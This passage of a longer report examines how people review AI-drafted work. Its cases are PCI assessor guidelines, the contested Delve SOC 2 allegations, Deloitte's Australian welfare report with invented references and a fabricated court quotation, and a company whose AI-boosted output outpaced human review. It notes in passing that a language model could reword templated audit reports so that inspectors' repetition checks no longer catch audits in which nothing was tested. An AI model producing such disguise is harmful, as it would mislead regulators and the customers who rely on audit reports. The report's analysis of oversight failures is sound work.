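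Participants who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points, so the trial is better evidence that warnings help than of how much they help. It also can't show whether the lights or the general accuracy figure caused the improvement. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than an administrator would normally see. When errors are rare, most warnings may be false alarms, and people may learn to ignore them.

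Seeing a failure also seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain with numbers this small, but the result suggests that a yearly training exercise with a few bad suggestions won't keep people alert until the next one.

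Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told people that they had missed cancers in mammograms. Those people then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge reduced misses when people searched for letters, but not when they searched for cancers.

Labelling a draft as AI-made is another common suggestion. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. The researchers then told them that a person had written one of the two, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human repair, and a few admitted that they did so because of what they had been told. A label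 can therefore make people trust a draft less without helping them find what is wrong with it.

For access policies, the lesson from the doctors' traffic lights is to warn about the particular suggestion. When the agent proposes merging two policies, ordinary software could compare the old and new versions and report, for example, that 14 people would no longer need a second proof of identity. It could also flag any new policy that doesn't exempt the emergency accounts. Both warnings give the administrator something specific to check without relying on the agent's account of its work.

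## Security audits: the payment-card rules for assessors and the allegations against Delve

A company's customers cannot see how carefully it reviews its firewall rules and access policies, so they usually rely on a report by an outside assessor who has examined the company's records and systems. AI tools can now draft much of such a report, and any false statement that gets through review can mislead those customers.

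### What an audit report is for

A retailer that takes card payments may need a report on whether it meets PCI DSS, the payment-card standard that the firewall examples are based on. An assessor qualified by the PCI Security Standards Council examines the evidence and writes the report.

Customers of a software company that holds their data more often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In it, a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on whether the company's security measures, which auditors call controls, are well designed and work in practice. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, sets the standards for these reports. Amy Pawlicki, one of its vice presidents, said in an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, that a SOC 2 report gives as much assurance as an audit of a company's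 accounts. One report may cover only security while another also covers privacy or the availability of the system, so a SOC 2 report is not a certificate.

The company writes the part of the report that describes its systems and lists its controls, and it signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs and carries out the tests, then writes the results and the opinion. In a Type II report, the fuller kind, the auditor tests how the controls worked over a period of months.

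According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*, some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier, and financial auditors rely on them too. Many buyers don't read past the signature. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes purchasing teams that demand the report, receive it and move on.

Someone independent has to sign the report because the company wants a favorable one and its staff would be assessing their own work. This applies separation of duties to a whole company. A licensed CPA must also answer to a state regulator and follow professional rules on ethics and competence, so giving a false opinion puts the CPA's own professional standing at risk.

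### What the payment-card rules let AI do

In March 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council published *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments*, guidelines that allow its assessors to use AI at most stages of their work.

| Stage | What AI may do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewing evidence** | Search policies, diagrams, code, configurations and logs for gaps, old dates and inconsistencies | Verify what the AI found |
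| **Work papers** | Organise data, draft summaries and diagrams, suggest what to investigate | Have someone qualified validate everything, such as a network engineer for a network diagram |
| **Remote interviews** | Schedule, transcribe and summarise | Confirm the transcript and summary with those involved |
| **Final report** | Suggest wording, including on whether the company complies | Compare the wording with the evidence, and have the lead assessor approve it |

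AI should not decide whether a company meets a requirement, interpret requirements that are complex or depend on context, inspect premises, or authorise the release of a report. The lead assessor and the assessor's firm are responsible for the result, including any mistakes the AI made.

In the last row of the table, suggesting is hard to distinguish from deciding. Suppose an AI tool writes "requirement met" 200 times and the assessor changes none of them. Formally, the assessor made 200 decisions, but the doctors and programmers who missed planted errors give good reason to doubt that all 200 got much thought. It would be safer for the assessor to record a conclusion before seeing the AI's wording, but the council does not ask for that.

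An assessor should get a client's consent before using an AI tool on the client's data. The assessor should explain which tasks the AI will do, how people will check its output, which models are involved, and how the firm will handle the data, and should tell the client about any significant changes later. Consent matters because audit evidence includes network diagrams and firewall settings, which would be very useful to an attacker, but it does less to make the report accurate. The assessor gives the explanation only to the client, not to the banks and business partners who may later read the report.

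The council separates checking the tool from checking each report. A firm should test the tool against known benchmarks before using it, and a qualified person who did not build it must validate its accuracy. For each final report, assessors should compare the AI's text with the raw evidence, and some of its results with manual work. Both checks are necessary because even a tool that is right 98% of the time will get about four findings wrong in a report with 200. But the council sets no minimum for accuracy or manual work, so two firms could follow the guidelines while doing very different amounts of checking.

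A client may use its own AI tool to monitor its compliance. The assessor cannot rely on that tool's conclusions and must independently take samples, examine systems and interview people.

### How atsec applies them

The security testing company atsec carries out payment-card assessments. Yan Liu, a principal consultant there, described the company's internal rules in the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, a series of interviews about AI in payment security.

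Staff at atsec may not put confidential client data into public AI tools, even ones for which the company has bought a commercial licence. The company prefers models that run on machines in its own offices. Staff must also disable AI features built into other software, because it is often unclear where those features send the text they read.

The council accepts the use of AI to search thousands of log entries for problems, but Liu would rather have AI write a script that does the search. A colleague can read the script, test it on a log with known faults, and run it again next year with the same result. These checks are harder to do with a model's summary of the log.

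Employees at atsec who use AI must review the output in detail, and the work then goes through the same quality checks as any other. They should also record where they used AI in important work and how they verified it. atsec always treats the employee as the author, while PCI DSS leaves open who counts as the author of an AI-drafted firewall script.

Liu gives no figures for how many errors these reviews find, so the interview shows what a careful policy looks like but not how well people follow it.

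### One requirement, from evidence to signature

Take the rule that a retailer must review its firewall rules at least once every six months. The details here are invented.

The assessor asks for the retailer's policy, its review records, a network diagram and a copy of the rules now running on the firewalls. With the retailer's consent, an AI tool at the assessor's firm reads the policy and the records and drafts a finding.

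```
Draft:  The policy requires a review every six months. Records show
        reviews on 14 January and 9 July. Requirement met.
```

The first two sentences are true. The assessor opens the records and sees that the July review covered two firewalls. The network diagram shows three, because the retailer installed the third at a new warehouse in May. The AI tool could also have found this mismatch if someone had asked it to compare the records with the diagram.

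The assessor then picks 20 rules from the running firewalls and asks what each is for. One of them opens port 5432 for a reporting server that the retailer switched off in March. The July review should have removed it. In an interview, the engineer explains that the review consisted of exporting the list of rules and getting a manager to sign it. This isn't in any of the documents, so a tool could not have found it by reading them.

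The assessor still has to judge what the evidence shows. A single leftover rule might be an oversight in an otherwise sound review. But together with a missing firewall and the engineer's account, it suggests that nobody really did the review, so the assessor rewrites the finding.

```
Final:  The 9 July review left out the warehouse firewall and kept a
        rule for a server switched off in March. The engineer confirmed
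        that nobody examined individual rules. Requirement not met.
```

A colleague checks the new text against the records, and the lead assessor approves and signs the report. The retailer can now do a proper review and ask the assessor to test again.

The AI tool drafted its finding in seconds. The sampling and the interview, which might take a morning, changed the conclusion. An assessor could have skipped them and signed the first draft, and a reader of the finished report would have had no way to tell that they were skipped.

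### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American startup, founded in 2023, whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that an anonymous group accused the company, which had been valued at $300 million, of fraud in March 2026. The accusations, which remain unproven, appear in the article *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), whose author claims to have worked for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with people at others.

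The article draws on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. According to deepdelver, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software in the section meant to describe the particular company. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its business, a network diagram or a signature. The article alleges that audit firms then approved such reports without examining anything.

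The most specific claim is that all 259 Type II reports said the auditor could not test one control because the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles during the period. If each company had a 98% chance of getting through the period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did would be 0.98²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 190. With a more realistic 90%, it would be less than one in a hundred billion. If the count is right, the sentence almost certainly came from a template, though that doesn't show what the auditors did afterwards.

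deepdelver also alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and public web pages that listed security measures before the client had done any work. The author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. So on the article's own account, the client also approved drafts that it should have corrected.

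### Delve's denial

Delve rejects the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not carry out audits or issue reports. Its software collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence, and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network.

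Delve argued that the near-identical text was normal overlap between companies adopting the same standard set of controls, and that auditors supply the templates. It denied producing fake evidence and said the ready-made minutes and policies were starting points that customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising.

Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, went further in a later reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that an attacker had apparently bought Delve's product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He said the posts mixed fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data out of context. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report."

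Kaushik also apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve, while growing quickly, "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched audit workflows, and offering customers free repeat audits. These steps fit either account, since a company with a real problem would take them, but so might one that needed to reassure worried customers.

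Both sides describe Delve as supplying draft reports and templates with a lot of shared text, but they disagree about whether the auditors then did any testing. Without testing, the final report is worthless even if everything in it is true. If the auditors did test, the report could still be sound, although including a ready-made opinion in the draft was a bad idea because it invites over-reliance.

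The auditors' work papers could settle this, since they should show who tested what and when. A comparison of the drafts with the final reports could too. If auditors had changed the results in 60 of 259 reports, for example, that would be strong evidence that someone had reviewed the drafts.

Scape, a Delve customer, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) the day after the article appeared. The statement distinguishes between whether Scape's controls exist and whether anyone properly verified them. This distinction is fair, because a company can be secure even if its report proves nothing, but an outsider who has only the report can't tell whether the company is secure.

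### What the auditors' body has done since

There appears to be no public finding by a court, a regulator or the AICPA on whether the allegations against Delve are true. The AICPA has acted on the general problem, without naming Delve.

*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, described software vendors that promised SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and sent their customers to networks of small accounting firms. It appeared a month before anyone outside Delve's circle of customers had heard of the leaked spreadsheet. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some reports that any five would differ only in the client's logo. O'Brien's firm competes for this work, and the journal belongs to the AICPA, so both have an interest in defending traditional audits.

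In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers how to look for the problem. These reviewers are outside accountants who examine a sample of an accounting firm's past work, not colleagues checking a single draft. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that examining one audit is often not enough. If the deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare about five audits led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits did not meet professional standards.

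This partly answers Delve's argument about overlap. Two companies can reasonably list the same control in the same words, but if one has 12 employees and the other has 900, they are much less likely to need the same tests on the same number of samples. Under the AICPA's rules, however, the audit firm that signed the report would be at fault, not the company that supplied the template.

In October the AICPA also proposed updating the criteria behind SOC 2 reports. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

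### Would the payment-card safeguards have helped?

The council's AI guidelines are a useful test, although they do not apply to SOC 2 reports. Suppose an audit firm had followed the guidelines, and the allegations about ready-made conclusions and absent auditors were true.

| Safeguard | What it could do about an empty sign-off | Does it depend on an honest assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare AI text with the raw evidence** | Expose a conclusion that has no evidence behind it | Yes, the assessor makes the comparison |
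| **Sample and test independently of the client's tools** | Stop an auditor from accepting whatever a platform displays | Yes |
| **Have someone who didn't build the tool validate it** | Find a tool that reports success whatever the evidence | Yes, the assessor's firm picks the person |
| **Tell the client about AI and get consent** | Prompt the client to ask who wrote the conclusions | Mostly, and a client in a hurry may not ask |
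| **Make the lead assessor answer for the report** | Give a regulator or customer someone to hold responsible | No, but only once an outsider has found the problem |

The first two safeguards address the alleged failure. An assessor who followed either one would have noticed at once that a report had an opinion but no description of the company. But an assessor willing to sign a report without reading it will also skip the comparison, and can still tick a box saying it was done. The guidelines help a conscientious assessor avoid being misled by an AI tool, as the council intended.

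Software could make one kind of empty sign-off harder by locking the conclusion field behind an approval gate until the assessor has attached the evidence and recorded the test. Nobody could then store a finished opinion in a template, though someone could still attach an irrelevant file and type "tested".

An outside comparison, like the AICPA's, does not rely on the signer, but it covers only firms that take part in the programme. Pawlicki pointed out that some people who sign SOC reports may not be enrolled, or may not even hold a licence.

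### AI, templates and commercial pressure

According to deepdelver, Delve's product contained hardly any AI, and its reports came from a template with the client's name filled in. Kaushik disputes this and cites more than 600 automated tests. Commentators often treat the affair as a warning about AI-written audits because Delve's marketing emphasized AI. If the critics are right about the AI, we can learn little from the case about how people review AI drafts.

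AI clearly played a part in one episode. Large customers send suppliers long security questionnaires. According to deepdelver, Delve's AI answered about 70% of one questionnaire using the client's policies. The policies were allegedly inaccurate, which made dozens of the answers inaccurate too. Kaushik cites the same 70% as proof that the AI works. Both can be right, since the tool may have repeated the policies faithfully. Nobody at the client corrected the answers, although deepdelver says people there knew some were false.

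AI could also make it harder to detect an audit in which nothing was tested. The leaked reports looked suspicious because they repeated the same sentences, including the same missing word, and the AICPA's inspectors also look for repetition. A language model could word all 494 reports differently and add plausible details about each company, even if nobody had done any testing. Inspectors would then learn little from comparing the prose and would have to ask for dated evidence, or call the client to ask whether anyone had interviewed the engineers.

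Commercial pressure could produce careless sign-offs with or without AI. deepdelver reports that Delve's price for a SOC 2 package fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during sales talks, even with a second certification and 200 hours of security testing added. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 article on ethics, lists arrangements that can compromise an auditor, such as getting most of its clients from one software vendor, letting the vendor set the deadline or audit fee, or being required by contract to pay the vendor for access to evidence. If safeguards can't reduce a serious threat of this kind, the auditor should turn down the work.

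A high number of reports per auditor is a simple warning sign. If a firm with ten auditors signed 1,000 reports a year, each auditor would have to finish about two a week. AI could cut the writing time, but someone would still have to choose samples, look at systems and talk to staff for each report, so the firm would reach its limit on review long before its limit on drafting.

The client, the vendor and the auditor may all be happy with a fast, clean report, because the person it could harm is a customer who isn't involved. IANS Research warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, so they have the best reason to check more than whether a report is signed. The Journal of Accountancy suggests asking whether the controls suit the industry and whether the tests are appropriate for those controls.

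Asking for an original record may work better still. deepdelver describes a client whose large customers asked for the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. According to its policies, the client had commissioned one, but it had only run an automated scan. The customers discovered this by asking for the results, after they had already been offered a signed SOC 2 report. The client lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

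## Deloitte's report to the Australian government: false references that passed review

Anyone can check a report's references by asking to see the originals, as those customers did with the claim about a penetration test. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte delivered the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent works. Deloitte's staff had reviewed the report before delivery, and the client's staff had checked its footnotes. Much of the correspondence is now public, so this failure is easier to trace than the disputed one at Delve.

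### The commission

In Australia, an IT system automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments, for example by pausing the payments. The rules and the system together are called the Targeted Compliance Framework. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), from December 2024 to June 2025 Deloitte checked whether the system followed the department's policies and business rules. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication.

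Deloitte had to deliver a statement of assurance and a final report with options for improvement. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. Its subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

### One approved use of AI and two others

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. Deloitte had given the employment department a proposal that covered the AI tools, their risks and the safeguards. After an internal assessment, the department agreed only to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's code. The tool ran on the department's own cloud account.

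At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's internal AI tool, to shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading court case on robodebt, and to complete and format citations according to a style guide. For the citations, they gave the AI their source list and drafts.

Deloitte says these tools caused errors in the citations. The letter doesn't mention the invented court quotation described below. Deloitte has not said that AI wrote the rest of the report, so on its account AI drafted only small parts of it.

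When a citation lacks a title, ordinary reference software leaves a gap, but a language model asked to complete the citation may fill in a plausible title. Some of the errors fit this explanation. The report cited an invented book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with the same publisher and year as a real book to which she had contributed a chapter. But an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams differs in title, journal, year and subject from the real one that Deloitte later substituted, and it is hard to see how formatting alone could have turned one into the other.

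### Two checks before publication

Deloitte had trained its team to review all AI output against the source materials. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some but not all of the errors. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, went further in an October apology, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Deloitte did not say in either letter who reviewed the citations or whether anyone tried to open the cited works.

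The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also checked the footnotes. Emails it released include a list of 12 faults that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July, three days before delivery. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. Someone had evidently tried the links, but the references to invented works had no links to try.

The timetable left little time for a more thorough check. The department had until the end of the next day to comment. Deloitte would spend Thursday dealing with comments and removing the "DRAFT" watermark, then deliver the report on Friday.

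### Discovery and correction

The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then came across the reference to the supposed book by Crawford, a professor at the same university. The title was outside her field, and he knew at once that the book was either "hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; the headline price is in US dollars).

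On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked about four suspicious sources, and the department passed the questions to Deloitte that afternoon. By 8.35pm Deloitte had sent back a list of replacement references. The list also included a citation of the invented book that the journalist had missed. Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

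Five days after that assurance, on 27 August, the newspaper pointed out that the report quoted a judge in the *Amato* case using words that did not appear in the court's orders. The report placed the quotation in paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders did not have. It also misspelt the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Deloitte later had to correct its summary of *Amato* in the main text.

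Deloitte also claimed in its September letter that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. The department denied this. In a letter of 8 September, which the department released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

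Deloitte repaid that sum, about 22% of the original contract value. It also reviewed both documents again under its Chief Risk Officer and sent corrected versions on 26 September. The department published the new report on 3 October.

The corrected report disclosed the client-approved use of AI on the system's code. It did not disclose the use of MyAssist and ChatGPT on the citations and the case summary, as HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out, even though Deloitte had linked those uses to the errors.

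### What would have caught each error

The times below are rough estimates for someone with access to a university library.

| Error in the report | Check that would have caught it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **A book that Crawford never wrote, cited in six footnotes** | Search the publisher's catalogue | 2 minutes |
| **An article that Adams never wrote** | Open the contents page of that issue of the journal | 3 minutes |
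| **A wrong title for an article by Terry Carney** | The same | 3 minutes |
| **An invented quotation from *Amato*** | Open the court's orders and search for the words | 5 minutes |
| **A case number that belongs to another case** | Look up the number | 1 minute |
| **Carney's article used to support a view he may not hold** | Read the article | An hour or more |

Checking all 141 footnotes in the final report would have taken 9.4 hours at four minutes each, or perhaps two days allowing for footnotes with several sources. A random sample of 20 would have taken 80 minutes to check and had about a 72% chance of including at least one of the eight footnotes that cited nonexistent works by Crawford or Adams.

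The department checked the references line by line after the errors became public. Staff marked some "Accurate" and others "Unable to find" or "This report does not exist". This was much better than testing links, but the results were inconsistent. Five footnotes gave the wrong number for the same Commonwealth Ombudsman report, and the department flagged three and passed two. Checking each source once, then applying the result wherever it appears, would avoid this and save time.

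### Why more senior readers may not help

A senior reader usually checks whether the conclusion follows, whether it fits the law, and whether the client can act on it. Verifying that the sources exist is a different task, because the reader has to stop reading and look them up.

The false quotation from *Amato* said that a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. Someone who knew about robodebt would expect a judge to say this, so an expert checking whether the reasoning was sound would have had little reason to question it. The footnote also looked right, with a case name, a year and paragraph numbers.

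Adding readers helps only if they might notice the problem. If three people each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a weak argument, it would get past all three about 34% of the time (0.7³). But if none of them looks up references, a convincing false one will get past three readers as easily as one. Each may also assume that an earlier reader has checked it, and so rely too much on colleagues as well as on AI. Rudge knew Crawford's work well enough to doubt the reference on sight, but a firm can't count on having such a reader for every footnote.

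It makes more sense to give source verification to a named person as a separate job, which requires patience and library access but not seniority. That person should open each work, confirm its details and find any quoted words, much as a payment-card assessor compares an AI-drafted finding with the raw evidence. If a link is missing, they should look harder. They should do all this after the last edit, since Deloitte's staff used AI on the citations at the end of the project. As with a router configuration, approval of one version shouldn't carry over to the next.

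A real source may also fail to support the argument it is cited for. Deloitte had cited Carney in recommending an overall strategy for developing the system. In its query, the newspaper said that Deloitte had used his work to justify a modular design, one built from separate parts, although he had argued against excessive restrictions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", since a modular system could make room for human assessment of complex cases. This doesn't show that Carney supports the design, though it may be a good argument for it. Only someone who had read the article and understood the subject could judge this, so verification can't replace expert review either.

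### Did the findings survive?

Deloitte wrote in a note in the corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*). The department also said that the report's substance remained.

Rudge disagreed, arguing in an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) that nobody could trust the recommendations when the report was based on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, a Guardian reprint, reports that he also noticed the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source.

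The replacement for Adams's invented article supports his suspicion. The invented article was supposedly about lessons from social security, but the real one is about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Deloitte introduced the real article with "Cf", which marks a source for comparison rather than direct support, and added a second article by other people. If the claim had come from a real source, Deloitte would presumably have cited that source.

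However, much of the report did not depend on academic references. Deloitte had examined the system's code, interviewed people and read internal documents. Its findings included defects in the system and weak links between the system's rules and the law, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, another copy of the Guardian's article. The false references do not disprove the defects in the code. Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

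So the findings about the system are probably sound where the code and records support them, but the legal discussion and the recommendations that rely on academic work deserve more doubt. An outside team could settle more of this by repeating some of the code analysis and tracing each recommendation to its evidence. Deloitte says the review under the Chief Risk Officer was independent of the project team, but it was not independent of Deloitte. The review also seems to have missed errors, since the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

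### Changes at Deloitte and in government contracts

The partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte by December 2025, according to an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Natalie James, the head of the employment department, believed the firm had also disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. Deloitte does not appear to have published any change to its review procedures. The government was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken its supplier code of conduct, and there seems to be no public record of the outcome.

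The Department of Finance, which manages the government's consulting panels, asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work. It also changed its standard contract documents, according to its *Correspondence about AI transparency in Commonwealth contracts*. An agency that asks for a quote now either consents to the use of AI or refuses it. If it consents, the supplier must describe which AI systems it would use, how, and to what extent. Under the new work orders, the supplier may use only approved AI systems, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records.

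Under a separate government plan for AI in the public service, consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* describes how a Canadian province also changed its contract templates after false citations turned up in a Deloitte Canada report.

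The Australian terms would have made Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI a clearer breach, and the records would have helped the department find the cause sooner. They might not have prevented the errors, because Deloitte already told its staff to check AI output against the sources, and a contractual requirement for "quality assurance checks" is much the same instruction in vaguer words. Suppliers may also fail to declare AI use they consider mere formatting.

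An agency could instead require a source file with every report. For each reference, the file would contain a link or a copy of the relevant page, and the name of the person who opened it. The agency could then check a sample in an hour or two before paying the final instalment, without working out whether AI had been used.

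## A company that doubled its output: what happened to review

Deloitte had one report to check, and one person could have checked its footnotes in about two days. A software company that drafts changes with AI may have thousands to review each month. At one such company, changes per developer doubled in less than a year, while the number of reviewers grew much more slowly.

### The target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by pull requests merged per engineer per month. It paid for commercial AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

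*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results. The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The increase came as developers adopted the tools and used them more heavily, while the announcement itself made little difference.

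Other factors, such as new projects or pressure from the target, could also have raised the number. So he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while coworkers without it went from 20 to 24. The researchers would attribute six of the developer's ten extra pull requests to AI.

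With this method, they estimate that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools, gave an average gain closer to 15%, and neither could clearly rule out zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because they treat most of the rise in early 2026 as something that happened to everyone. Reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

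The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this gives them a reason to. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Reviewers therefore had more changes to read, and typically longer ones.

### Fewer human reviews, and more silent ones

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 because more people were writing them, and writing them faster. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

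| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests with at least one human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Pull requests with an AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **Pull requests that people approved without comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **Median reviewer's reviews with a comment, per month** | about 3 | about 3 |

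People still approved half of all pull requests without comment, but the total was much larger, so there were many more of these silent approvals. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved silently rose from a little over half to roughly 70%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and simply approved everything else.

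A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read it closely and found nothing wrong. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined five large software projects and found that 64.7% of the pull requests had no review comments. ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", a common approval message.) In a selection that the researchers read by hand, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among pull requests without comments as among those with them. But the problems that the changes approved without comment were supposed to fix did not come back significantly more often.

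The researchers also found that authors more often made further changes after a silent approval. Unless those changes cancel the approval, as they should for a router configuration, the company may merge something nobody has reviewed.

A company-wide rise in silent approvals is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but silence is weak evidence about any one approval. To find out whether people had read the changes, an auditor would need other data, such as how long each reviewer had the change open.

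Newman et al. cite this company as a case where an output target led AI review to "largely replace human review". That slightly overstates it, because people still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes. It is also hard to tell how much of the decline in human review was due to AI review, because the company introduced it for everyone at about the same time, which left no comparison group. He et al. report the review figures as trends and don't measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught, which depends on how those reviewers work and what authority they have.

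### Where the changes waited

The company labelled the pull requests that it attributed to AI, and by the end these were about 90% of the total. He and colleagues compared them with unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. The labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, and about 22% longer overall. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

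That pattern suggests that reviewers spent the extra time trying to understand the changes rather than sending them back for repair. This would fit a complaint from the developers in Newman and colleagues' study, who said that authors more often cannot explain their own changes. But the developers may also have given AI the harder jobs, and the comparison can't rule that out.

Company-wide delays seemed to improve after a bad year. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from start to finish. That figure fell in early 2026, and a manager watching only that figure would have concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

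Among pull requests that a human reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before output rose, 114 at the peak and still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without waiting for a person.

### What a flat revert rate can and cannot detect

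Doubling output does not seem to have caused a wave of obvious failures at the company. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues looked at whether authors had to repair AI-labelled changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, authors followed an AI-labelled change with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than they followed other changes, but they also followed it with a new feature 4.8 points more often. The gap between the two figures is too small to suggest extra repairs, and these authors were apparently just busier.

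This is reassuring. If human reviewers had been catching many serious and visible faults, and the AI reviewers had caught none, reverts and repairs should have gone up when people stopped reviewing a fifth of the changes. So either the AI reviewers caught a good share of these faults, the drafts had fewer of them, or the human reviews that were dropped had not been catching many.

But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Nobody reverts an over-wide firewall rule while everything works, so a company could approve one every week and still record no reverts. The repair test also counts only fixes made by the original author, in the same repository, within the first two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that was found a month later.

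Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change, especially when an AI tool can write the patch in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones. The researchers could not tell because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

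If the company reverts the same share of changes but makes 3.1 times as many, it has 3.1 times as many reverts to deal with. The revert rate also doesn't measure whether staff still understand the code, and maintaining that understanding is one reason to have colleagues read it.

The evidence therefore counts against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues say, but not against a slow one. Incident records and a search for permissions wider than anyone requested would help show whether a slow decline occurred.

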